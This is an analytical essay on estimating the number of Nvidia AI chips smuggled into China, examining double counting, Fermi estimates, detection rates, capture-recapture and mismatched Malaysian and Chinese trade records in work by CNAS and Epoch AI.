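A smuggled server can appear in the evidence once when it leaves a legitimate supply chain and again when a dealer sells it in China. The sales reported by the Financial Times may well include some of the Supermicro servers. The $1 billion in reported sales covers roughly April to July 2025, and the $510 million of Supermicro servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May. The article also mentions Supermicro products repeatedly, especially in connection with Gate of the Era.

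The two amounts could overlap heavily. Prosecutors value the servers at what the pass-through company paid, while the newspaper's figure is what buyers paid in China. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the $510 million of servers would have sold for between $765 million and $1.02 billion. That batch could account for most of the sales that the Financial Times found, but it probably doesn't, because the newspaper also mentions Dell and Asus products, and other smugglers were selling Supermicro servers too. Nobody has published what share of the sales each accounted for.

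Adding the newspaper's 44,000 H100e to the 282,000 in the list of cases would give 326,000, but up to 44,000 of those might be duplicates. Epoch AI avoids double counting by keeping separate tallies of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and chips on sale in China. It builds an estimate from each tally and combines the estimates only at the end. William's 2,400 chips appear in both tallies, which would be a problem only if the tallies were added together.

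Other duplicates are easier to miss. CNAS mentions three people arrested in Singapore on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. Epoch AI's list instead has separate entries for Aperia at $250 million and Li Ming at $140 million, which add up to $390 million and are presumably the same case. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips, but an estimator would have to check that they don't belong to a case already on the list before adding them.

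Dollar figures are particularly easy to double count. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records, reviewed by Reuters, that show $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025, almost three times the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported. But the larger figure includes deposits, loans, linked transactions and about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The same servers could be counted in a purchase contract, a loan to pay for it, a customer's deposit and a rental agreement.

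Repetition can also make one source look like several. C4ADS gives the same $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports, but it took the figure from press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm those reports. Its own research on Megaspeed was about who owns the company.

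## Building an estimate from uncertain factors

Nobody has counted all the chips smuggled into China, but reporters have counted dealers and asked some of them how much they sell. Multiplying the number of dealers by the average dealer's annual sales gives an estimate for the whole market, including deals that no reporter heard about. This is a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The method helps when we know more about each factor than about the total.

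### The two pathways for 2024

CNAS modelled two ways of getting chips into China. In the first, smugglers set up shell companies abroad, buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and ship them to dealers in China under false labels. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips in bulk, apparently for their own data centres, and send some of them on to China.

| Pathway | Factor | Range |
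|---|---|---|
| Dealers | Number of dealers | 38 to 150 |
| Dealers | Chips per dealer per month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Cloud companies | Number of companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud companies | Chips that each company orders per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud companies | Share of those chips sent to China | 40% to 99% |

The range for the number of dealers starts from the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70, which roughly matched what CNAS found in its own search of online marketplaces. CNAS assumed the true number could be half that, because some dealers may have nothing to sell or may run several shopfronts, or double that, because others don't advertise.

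The figures for cloud companies are based on less evidence. CNAS counted roughly ten providers in each of four countries (Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam) and assumed that at most a quarter of them would be smuggling, which gives the upper end of ten companies. It capped orders at 100,000 chips a year because larger orders tend to make the news. A front company also has to keep some of its chips, since a data centre that uses little power and has no customers looks suspicious.

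CNAS then gave a 75% chance that only the dealer pathway mattered in 2024 and a 20% chance that both pathways did. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the framework is wrong, which the model represents with random noise. These weights are judgements, based mostly on how much of the press coverage concerned dealers.

### Multiplying the ranges by hand

The dealer pathway is simple enough to work out with a pocket calculator. If two factors are log-normal and independent of each other, their product is log-normal too. Its median is the product of their medians, and its σ comes from adding their σ values in quadrature, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

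σ(product) = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

For the number of dealers, the median is about 75 and σ is 0.42. Sales of 17 to 1,000 chips a month are 204 to 12,000 a year, so the median is √(204 × 12,000), or about 1,565. σ depends on how likely the range is to contain the true value, which the CNAS appendix doesn't state. Epoch AI, which reuses the range, treats it as a 95% interval. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, compared with 3.29 for a 90% interval, so σ is ln(12,000/204)/3.92, or 1.04.

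The median for the total is therefore 75 dealers times 1,565 chips per dealer, or about 118,000 chips (using unrounded inputs). Its σ is √(0.42² + 1.04²), or 1.12. The ends of the 90% interval lie 1.645 standard deviations from the median, which is a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.12), or about 6.3. Dividing and multiplying 118,000 by that factor gives an interval of about 19,000 to 745,000 chips.

Two mistakes are easy to make here. One is to treat 204 to 12,000 as a 90% interval, which would widen the result to between 14,000 and 1 million. The other is to multiply the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together, which gives 7,800 to 1.8 million. That range is far too wide for a 90% interval, because the factors are unlikely to both be near their lower ends or both be near their upper ends.

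Epoch AI gives the published CNAS result as 136,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 17,000 to 772,000, so the hand calculation comes close without using the cloud pathway. The cloud pathway accounts for most of the remaining difference. If we read its three ranges as 90% intervals of log-normal distributions, it contributes a median of about 63,000 chips when it operates, and the two pathways together have a median of about 220,000. If we mix the scenarios in CNAS's proportions but leave out the noise, the median is about 140,000.

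The distribution also gives the chance that the total exceeds a particular threshold. By the published figures, the chance that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 chips in 2024 is about 60%. That fits the CNAS paper's statement that the number was "more likely than not" above 100,000, but not its statement that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000.

### Which factor to research

Each factor contributes the square of its σ to the variance of the total on the log scale. The square is 1.08 for sales per dealer and 0.17 for the number of dealers, so sales per dealer account for 1.08/1.25, or about 86%, of that variance.

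Knowing the exact number of dealers would only reduce the interval ratio from 40 to 31, so another search for shopfronts would add very little. Halving the σ for sales per dealer would reduce the ratio to 9. That would mean narrowing the 95% interval for annual sales from 204–12,000 to about 565–4,330. A few dealers' complete accounts for a year might be enough to do this, if those dealers were reasonably typical.

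The 86% depends on the ranges being sensible, though. If CNAS was overconfident about the number of dealers, its range for that factor is too narrow, and the factor matters more than calculated. Variance shares can't be used to check which ranges are too narrow.

### When simulation is needed, and what it can't add

The shortcut for products fails when a model adds log-normal quantities, because their sum isn't log-normal. It also fails when a factor has a hard limit (a company can't divert more than 100% of its chips) or when the model mixes several scenarios. The full CNAS model has all three features, so it needs a Monte Carlo simulation.

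In each run, the computer picks a scenario at random according to the weights. It then draws a random value for every factor in that scenario and calculates the total. After many runs, it sorts the totals. The middle one is the median, and the values 5% of the way in from either end are the limits of the 90% interval.

With enough draws, a simulation's random error becomes tiny. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws to estimate smuggling in 2025, and the median of 312,000 H100e has a random error of only about 0.1%, or 300 H100e. But the same simulation had earlier given a median of 240,000. The median rose by 30% when ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling in response to news of the Supermicro indictment. More draws would not have shown that the earlier lower bound was too low, because a simulation does not test its inputs.

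Raising a lower bound also tends to narrow the interval relative to its median. An estimator who learns of a huge scheme that everyone had missed may therefore produce a result that looks more certain than before. Sometimes the added certainty is justified, because the discovery rules out low values. But the discovery also suggests that other schemes may still be hidden, so the upper end should probably rise too.

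Testing a model requires information that didn't go into it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a factor model that estimates Nvidia's worldwide chip sales by dividing revenue from each type of chip by an estimated average price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 in 2024. The model put sales through October 2025 at 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (H100s and H200s) and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI could compare these results with the company's own figures, disclosed by Jensen Huang, for sales outside China, which were 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells.

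The model's count was about 8% too high for Hoppers and 15% too low for Blackwells. The Hopper comparison is a weak test, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. The Blackwell comparison is a better test, because Epoch AI based those prices on analysts' estimates and press reports. Setting every Blackwell price to the bottom of its range would raise the model's count only to about 2.9 million, so uncertainty about prices can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI suspects, among other things, that it assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, an error that simulating the price ranges more carefully would not have revealed. Nobody has published a comparable count of smuggled chips.

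### Do dealers' sales vary together?

The calculation of 118,000 chips uses the same sales figure for every dealer. In a simulation, every dealer might therefore sell 12,000 chips a year in one run and 204 in the next. This makes extreme totals fairly common and the interval very wide.

The alternative, drawing a separate figure for each dealer, would give an implausibly precise estimate for a black market that researchers know from a few dozen interviews. Large and small dealers would cancel out in the total. One dealer's sales have a relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 140%. For the total of 75 independent dealers, we divide that by √75, which gives 16%. With exactly 75 dealers, the 90% interval would run from roughly 150,000 to 260,000 chips.

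Separate draws are correct if the range of 204 to 12,000 describes how much dealers differ from one another, while a shared draw is correct if it describes how unsure we are about the average dealer. The range surely describes some of both. Dealers differ in size, but they also depend on the same supply of chips and face the same changes in enforcement. If reporters have mostly met unusually large dealers, the evidence is also wrong about all of them in the same direction.

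Epoch AI therefore uses a hierarchical model, in which each dealer's sales are the product of a typical value, a shock that affects the whole market, and that dealer's own variation:

sales of dealer i = typical sales × market shock × individual variation of dealer i

The individual variation mostly averages out across dealers, but the market shock doesn't. The table shows how much this affects the 2024 dealer calculation. The middle row assumes, purely for illustration, that the market shock accounts for half of the log variance in sales.

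| How the model draws dealers' sales | Median | 90% interval | Interval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared figure | 118,000 | 19,000 to 745,000 | 40 |
| Half shared, half individual | 155,000 | 38,000 to 628,000 | 16 |
| Separate figures | 200,000 | 96,000 to 418,000 | 4.4 |

The medians differ even though all three versions have the same mean, about 221,000 chips. A few very large dealers raise mean sales per dealer to about 2,700 chips, well above the median of 1,565. When the model draws each dealer's sales separately, nearly every run includes some of these large dealers, so the total stays close to its mean. When it draws one figure for all dealers, most runs have no large dealers, and in a few runs every dealer is large. How the model treats dependence can therefore change the median estimate by two-thirds on the same evidence.

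Dependence between factors also affects the width of the interval. The rule for adding σ values assumes that the number of dealers is unrelated to how much each one sells. A boom might increase both, but if the supply of chips is fixed, more dealers means fewer chips for each. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two factors would widen the 90% interval to between 14,000 and 1 million chips, while a correlation of −0.5 would narrow it to between 27,000 and 524,000. The median would stay at 118,000. Nobody has evidence on which correlation is closer to the truth, so treating the factors as independent is a reasonable compromise.

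### Epoch AI's resale estimate

Epoch AI extended the dealer calculation to cover 2025. It calls the result a resale estimate, as opposed to its diversion estimate, which starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains.

For 2024, Epoch AI kept the CNAS ranges. For 2025, it widened the range for the number of dealers to 20–200, because reporters had published less about how many there were and the market could have grown or shrunk. The change also lowered the median to 63 dealers, a sixth below the 2024 median, although Epoch AI doesn't argue that the number probably fell.

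It also split 2025 into the periods before, during and after the H20 ban, so that it could assume larger dealers during the ban. For that period it set the 99th percentile of sales per dealer at an annual rate of 40,000 chips. This allows for companies as large as Gate of the Era, which sold about $400 million worth of chips in roughly three months. At the ratio of chips to dollars that Epoch AI uses for the Financial Times report, that is about 9,600 chips, or 38,000 a year. The largest of about 60 dealers should be somewhere near the 99th percentile, so the choice looks reasonable.

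Dividing the year creates another problem with dependence. Suppose a model splits a year into three equal periods and draws sales independently for each, from the same distribution it would otherwise have used for the whole year. High and low periods partly cancel out, so the σ of annual sales falls from 1.04 to about 0.71 and the interval ratio falls from 31 to 10. The result looks three times as precise, although the estimator has no new information.

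To prevent this, Epoch AI multiplies all three periods by the same random log-normal factor, with a σ of 0.5. In 90% of runs, this factor lies between about 0.44 and 2.3. Epoch AI chose this σ so that the spread for 2025 would match the spread for 2024. The width of the 2025 estimate therefore rests partly on an assumption that we know about as much about 2025 as about 2024. That seems fair, because there were fewer reports on the number of dealers in 2025 but better ones on the largest sales.

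Some smuggled chips never pass through dealers whom a reporter could find, because companies arrange the imports themselves. Epoch AI estimates that 82% of smuggled chips go through visible dealers (90% interval 57% to 96%) and scales up its total to match, which adds 22% at the median. It puts the share this high mainly because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the open market is busy, and because all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. Some of those cases came from prosecutors, who can also uncover private arrangements. Cases from reporters alone would be weak evidence, because reporters are much more likely to discover a scheme that involves middlemen looking for customers.

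Finally, Epoch AI converts chips to H100e, assuming that about 83% of the chips in 2024 were H100s or H200s and about half of those in 2025 were B200s or B300s. The median for both years together is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The top of this interval is 10 times the bottom, compared with 40 times for CNAS. Much of the difference probably comes from the hierarchical model and from adding two years together, since Epoch AI had no better evidence on ordinary dealers' sales. Because Epoch AI took its most important range from CNAS, the two estimates would share any error in that range.

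### Choosing the ranges

CNAS set the lower end of that range, 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year, at roughly the average of the figures in news reports, which was about 200. The median of 1,565 is almost eight times that average. If dealers sold only 200 chips a year each, 75 dealers would sell 15,000, which is less than the lower end of the 90% interval for the total.

CNAS had reasons for a higher estimate. News reports mostly describe individual orders, and a dealer may fill many in a year. Some dealers said their orders typically ran to hundreds of chips a month, and the largest operations may have avoided reporters. But CNAS also points out that reporters are more likely to write about large orders than small ones, which is a reason for a lower estimate.

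We can check the range against what reporters found. If the range describes differences between dealers, about 30 of the 75 should sell more than 2,000 chips a year, and about 10 should sell more than 4,800. The reports that CNAS collected include only three orders of at least 2,000 chips, for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. This is a reason to suspect that the median is too high rather than too low, but it doesn't refute the range, since reporters spoke to only some of the dealers and rarely learned their annual totals.

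The estimate may also count some chips more than once. Most of the dealers reporters interviewed said they worked with several distributors. If one dealer sells a chip to another, who sells it to a customer, multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer counts that chip twice. If chips were sold an average of 1.5 times inside China, the estimate of 118,000 would correspond to only 79,000 imported chips. The CNAS appendix allows for dealers with more than one shopfront but doesn't mention this problem.

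A log-normal distribution has no maximum, so the upper end needs to be checked separately against world supply. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earned about $102 billion from AI computing products in the year to January 2025. If about 80% of that came from H100s and H200s at around $28,000 each, it sold about 2.9 million of them. The upper end of the dealer interval, 745,000 chips, would be about a quarter of that. Smugglers could have taken that many, but it would be remarkable if they did so without causing an obvious shortage elsewhere. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applied a similar check to an earlier forecast, whose upper bound came to about 4% of world production.

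In about one run in 500, a simulation of the dealer pathway would have smugglers bringing in more chips than Nvidia's entire output of H100s and H200s for the year. An estimator can cut off the distribution at some plausible share of world supply. This would barely change the median but noticeably lower the mean, because the highest 5% of outcomes contribute about 30% of the mean. The upper tail is therefore especially important to anyone who uses the mean, for instance to calculate the expected cost of smuggling.

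A model can also be wrong because it omits or underweights a pathway, which is probably the largest error in the CNAS model. It gave the cloud pathway only a 20% chance of mattering in 2024. Since then, the two largest known cases have both resembled that pathway much more than they resembled small dealers buying through resellers. The pass-through company in the Supermicro case allegedly ordered servers in bulk, and Megaspeed, which may or may not have diverted chips, is a cloud company.

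The evidence supports the ranges for the cloud pathway much better than its weight. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips over about three years, which is within the assumed limit of 100,000 a year. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find are 37% of those imports, just below the bottom of the assumed range for diversion. If we take it as certain that both pathways operated in 2024 and change nothing else, the median rises from about 140,000 chips to about 220,000. The doubts about sales per dealer point to a lower median, so the published median may be closer to the truth than either of its parts.

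CNAS did not list Malaysia among the countries where it looked for possible fronts, yet Megaspeed has data centres there. Trade records also suggest smuggling through Malaysia. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs but have less reason to deceive Chinese customs, which may be why the servers appear in only one country's records.

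At the price per chip implied by the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. If half arrived in 2024, this route alone would have carried about 50,000 chips that year, which would rule out the low end of the CNAS interval. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, and some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips.

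## Correcting for smuggling that was never detected

The dealer model estimates the whole market at once. The alternative is to start from the known cases and scale them up. This requires the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled compute that has come to public notice:

total smuggled = confirmed amount / detection rate

If the known cases involve 100,000 H100e and half of all smuggled compute is detected, the total is 200,000 H100e. However, nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips.

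### Epoch AI's diversion estimate

Epoch AI's dozen cases involve 282,000 H100e. Using the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed reduced that to 189,000, and multiplying by 80% to account for accuracy reduced it to 151,000. Dividing by Epoch AI's median estimated detection rate of 24.5% gives a total of about 616,000 H100e, or about three undetected H100e for each one detected.

The total is extremely sensitive to the rate.

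| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,510,000 |
| 24.5% | 616,000 |
| 60% | 252,000 |
| 80% | 189,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation, which also varies the amounts in each case, has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate between 10% and 80% gives almost the same interval. The detection rate accounts for about 90% of the variance on the log scale, so further research on the individual cases would hardly narrow the interval.

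Errors in the assumed detection rate matter most when the rate is low. Lowering it from 10% to 5% would add 1.5 million H100e to the smuggling estimate, but lowering it from 80% to 75% would add only 13,000. World supply rules out very low rates. At 1%, smugglers would have taken 15 million H100e, about three-quarters of all the AI compute in the world.

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. If the distribution is log-normal, the footnote's range and median are consistent with each other, because √(10% × 60%) is 24.5%, but the main text's range would have a median of 28%, not 25%.

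The published result fits the main text's range better than the footnote's. Dividing 151,000 by 28% gives about 534,000, and roughly allowing for uncertainty in the cases gives an interval of about 176,000 to 1.62 million. The same calculation with the footnote's range gives a median of 616,000 and an interval that starts at about 230,000. So the simulation probably used 10% to 80%, and the footnote may describe another version of the model.

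Epoch AI also says it is "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. Its diversion estimate doesn't support that much confidence, since it implies about a one in five chance of a lower total. The final estimate, which also uses the resale evidence, still implies a chance of a little over 5%.

### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI says that evidence on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced its choice. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud.

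The corporate figure matches the result of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, which estimates how much fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. The three economists compared how often frauds came to light at these companies and at others. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The scrutiny surely missed some, so the true share is probably lower.

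This rate may not carry over to chips. Listed companies publish audited accounts, which investors, employees and regulators in the same country can challenge. Smuggled chips end up where American investigators can't search and where selling them is legal. On the other hand, they may be easier to trace, because they have serial numbers and nearly all come from one designer through a few server makers. I would guess that the obstacles to detection matter more, but there is little evidence either way.

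Another difference is that the fraud study measures the share of fraudulent companies that get caught, whereas Epoch AI needs the share of smuggled computing power that gets detected. The two shares could differ widely if large schemes are easier or harder to detect than small ones.

Epoch AI's other argument is that detection is easier than interception. Customs officers have to find a shipment while it is moving, but investigators who catch a smuggler later can also learn about the earlier shipments. Suppose each shipment has a 2% chance of exposing the whole scheme, independently of the others. The chance that a scheme with n shipments comes to light is then

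1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which is 18% for ten shipments and 87% for a hundred. If most chips travel in long-running schemes, most of them could eventually become known even though customs stops very few.

This is a good reason to expect the detection rate to be higher than the interception rate, but the calculation probably overstates the difference. The risks aren't independent, because a smuggler who has found a safe route or a cooperative official can use it repeatedly. Exposing a scheme also doesn't always reveal how much was smuggled. Even the Supermicro indictment leaves open how many of the servers reached China.

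The resale estimate provides a rough check on Epoch AI's assumed detection rate. If the resale median of 700,000 H100e is right, the 151,000 in known cases are about 22% of the total, which is close to that assumption. But the resale interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million is consistent with detection rates from about 7% to 66%. Using resale evidence to set the detection rate would also make the resulting diversion estimate depend on the resale estimate.

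### Detection takes time

A detection rate needs a date, because smuggling can take years to become public. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began in late 2023, but the indictment came in March 2026. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Blackwell rack found in Shanghai had gone to a Malaysian customer as a sample unit in late 2025, about a year before its discovery became public. Such delays are normal for trade crime. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) notes that tariff evasion cases often take years to build.

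Epoch AI published its estimate only four months after the period it covers. By then, investigators had had more than a year to uncover shipments from 2024 but much less time to uncover those from late 2025. Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so a large part of the total was recent. This is a reason to choose a lower detection rate than studies of tax evasion or fraud would suggest, if those studies allowed many years for cases to surface.

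The detection rate should rise as old cases come to light. Applying a rate of 24.5% to the cases known in February 2026, before the Supermicro indictment, would have given an estimated total of about 270,000 H100e from about 66,000 confirmed. A month later, with the indictment included, the same method would have given 616,000, even though the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had not changed.

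The news should raise both the total and the detection rate. The total should rise somewhat because few people had expected a scheme that large. The rate should also rise, because the allowance for undetected smuggling already included some of those chips, but by less than the increase from 11% to 24.5% that would keep the total at 616,000. Updating Epoch AI's case list without reconsidering the rate will therefore tend to produce a total that is too high.

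Insurers have a similar problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet. They look at how claims from earlier years grew over time and assume that recent years will follow the same pattern. A dozen smuggling cases, two of which dominate the total, are too few to show such a pattern.

### Large and small schemes

The argument about repeat offenders implies that large schemes are more likely to be detected, because they usually involve more shipments. They also involve more employees, paperwork and electricity. A single detection rate for all smuggling would then be wrong, and the resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

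After the accuracy discount, Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 129,000 H100e and the ten smaller cases for about 22,000. The table applies separate rates to the two groups. All of the rates except 24.5% are invented.

| Rate for large schemes | Rate for small schemes | Total (H100e) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | 24.5% | 620,000 | 24.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 440,000 | 34% |
| 60% | 5% | 660,000 | 23% |
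| 15% | 40% | 910,000 | 17% |

If investigators find most large schemes, the estimate for large schemes falls by more than half. Small schemes can make up the difference only if nearly all of them go undetected. In the last row, the largest schemes are instead the hardest to detect. That could happen if large Chinese companies arrange their own imports through loyal subsidiaries, while small dealers advertise online and talk to reporters.

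If the detection rate is 24.5%, about 465,000 H100e of smuggled compute went undetected. That would take seven more schemes the size of the average of Supermicro and Megaspeed, or about 200 the size of the average smaller case. Seven more schemes that large seems like a lot, given how much attention the two known ones attracted. Two hundred small schemes is easier to believe, since CNAS thinks there may be as many as 150 dealers, though many of them probably share suppliers. A mix is more likely than either, with perhaps three or four large schemes and around a hundred small ones.

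### Coverage when the total is known

Researchers who list AI supercomputers also miss some, but they can measure how much they miss. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares the number of chips in its dataset with estimates of how many manufacturers produced or sold.

| Chip | Public estimate | In the dataset | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2.5 to 4.5 million | 830,000 | 20% to 37% |
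| A100 | 1.5 to 3 million | 234,000 | 8% to 16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google's TPUs | Over 4 million | 95,000 | Under 4% |
| A800 and H800 | Over 200,000 | 2,000 | Under 1.5% |
| H20 | 1 million | None | 0% |
| All chips in the comparison | 9.6 to 13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9% to 12.5% |

(Dividing the rounded figures for the H100 and H200 gives 18% to 33%, slightly below the published coverage.)

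Coverage depends on whether companies benefit from publicity. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and like to announce successful projects, while Google uses its TPUs (its own AI chips) internally and has little reason to describe more than a few systems. Companies may announce only their largest clusters. Coverage also varies between companies that buy the same chips, from 43% for Meta to about 3% for ByteDance and nothing for Apple.

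Scaling up the dataset's 2,000 A800s and H800s using the share of H100s it captures would give an estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 chips, but the true number is over 200,000. The Chinese owners of these chips bought them legally but still had reason to avoid American attention. Owners of smuggled chips have more reason to hide them.

Overall coverage can hide gaps for particular chips. Judging by an estimate from the market research company IDC, the dataset contains 10% to 20% of China's total computing performance, about the same as its coverage of the United States. But it contains almost none of the Nvidia chips designed for China.

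Even here, the correction is only as accurate as the outside total. Estimates of H100 and H200 production differ by a factor of 1.8, so estimates of coverage differ by the same factor. For smuggled chips, there is no production figure to compare with, and the total is what the estimator is trying to find.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without knowing what share they catch. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If 100 of the fish in the lake have marks and a tenth of the second batch is marked, there are probably about 1,000 fish. This is capture-recapture, and the general formula is

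N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two batches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the total. Researchers use the same method on hidden human populations by comparing two lists, such as hospital and police records of drug users.

Epoch AI publishes two lists that look suitable. Its table of diversion evidence has 12 cases, and its table of resale evidence has six entries with a number of chips, excluding Gate of the Era, whose sales are part of the Financial Times total. Five cases appear in both tables, so the formula gives 12 × 6 / 5, or about 14 cases in total. The two tables already contain 13 different cases, so investigators and reporters would seem to have missed only about one.

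That is far too optimistic. Capture-recapture assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Here, the same reporting put the five shared cases on both lists. When a reporter interviews a dealer like William, the article describes both how he obtained the chips and how he sold them. Epoch AI reasonably enters the case in both tables, but both entries come from a single discovery.

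Removing the five shared cases leaves seven cases of diversion and one resale entry, the Financial Times total. If none of the seven supplied the chips in that total, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no finite estimate. If some of the chips came from the Supermicro scheme, as they may well have, the overlap is one and the formula gives seven cases. With lists this short, we can't tell whether almost all smuggling is known or hardly any.

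The number of cases is also a poor measure of the number of chips. The college student with six A100s and Supermicro with 80,000 chips each count as one case, while the Financial Times entry combines sales by several dealers.

Serial numbers would solve some of these problems. If researchers could check the serial numbers of a random sample of 200 restricted chips in Chinese data centres, and 50 came from schemes that were already public, the detection rate would be about 25%. But nobody outside China can draw such a sample. Chips also arrive in batches, so a rack of 72 from one shipment gives little more information than a single chip.

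The Shanghai rack is the closest thing to one draw from this sample, but it is hard to classify because Gigabyte hasn't named its Malaysian customer. The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. Depending on who the customer was, the rack might belong to a known case or a new one.

### Mirror trade statistics

Trade statistics offer another way to look for hidden shipments, because customs officers in the exporting and importing countries should each record the same shipment. Researchers call these paired records mirror statistics, and a difference between them may mean that someone lied to customs officers in one of the countries.

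*Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei, 2004) made this method famous by comparing Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong. Some goods appeared only in Hong Kong's records, and these "missing imports" were larger for products with higher taxes. When the tax rate was one percentage point higher, evasion was about 3% higher.

Fisman and Wei looked for evasion in the relationship between the tax rate and the gap in trade records, rather than treating the whole gap as evasion. Trade records disagree for many innocent reasons, but most of these have nothing to do with tax rates, so that relationship is much better evidence of evasion than the gap alone.

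*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, finds that exports are missing from Malaysia's records. China recorded server imports from Malaysia worth about six times the exports that Malaysia recorded, a gap of $3.2 billion.

A recent seizure shows how smuggling could produce this gap. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 AI servers, worth $12.2 million, that the shippers had declared as electric components. The servers were passing through a free trade zone on their way to another Asian country, which officials did not name. If the shipment had got through, Malaysia would not have recorded an export of servers. If it was going to China and the importer declared it correctly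 there, the two countries' records would have differed by $12.2 million.

Smugglers had less reason to lie to Malaysian customs in 2024, though, because Malaysia only began requiring permits to export or transship these chips in 2025. They might still have wanted to keep their shipments out of records that American investigators could request.

There are several innocent explanations:

- Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made but exports by where they are going next. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it through Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia does make many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled racks in Johor since 2023 and that Supermicro's new capacity there, up to 5,000 racks a month, began shipping at the end of 2024.
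- The servers may not contain restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explains that the four-digit customs code for computers covers everything from cheap laptops to AI servers. More detailed codes exclude laptops but don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, or legal H20 servers from illegal H100 servers.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values don't. This usually adds only a few per cent, so it can't explain a sixfold difference.

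The first explanation worries me most, because server production in Malaysia grew during the same period as the smuggling. Other customers' records would help test it. If Japan and Germany also record several times more server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records sending them, the Chinese gap probably reflects how countries assign origin. If only China's records show a large gap, smuggling becomes much more likely. Another test, closer to Fisman and Wei's, is whether China records fewer imports of electric components from Malaysia than Malaysia records exporting to it, as we should expect if smugglers regularly label servers as components.

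Malaysia had enough chips to supply the missing exports. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese figures putting the country's GPU imports at $4.9 billion in 2024 and $6.5 billion in the first four months of 2025. These figures are rough, since they reached the press through a post on X. Even official totals vary with the source. TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion and Tom's Hardware puts them at $1.9 billion, though both cite Taiwan's trade administration.

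To convert the $3.2 billion gap into computing power, we need a price per H100e. Epoch AI's case list suggests several.

| Source of the price | Price per H100e | Computing power for $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, mostly B200s | $15,300 | 210,000 H100e |
| Supermicro, half B200s | $17,700 | 180,000 H100e |
| Aperia and Li Ming, H100s | $25,000 | 130,000 H100e |
| William, H100s at Chinese resale prices | $50,000 | 64,000 H100e |

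The middle two rows are probably the most useful for a period in which smugglers moved from H100s to B200s. They give 130,000 to 180,000 H100e if smuggled AI servers account for the whole gap. The estimate would be lower if importers declared what Chinese buyers paid instead of the manufacturer's price.

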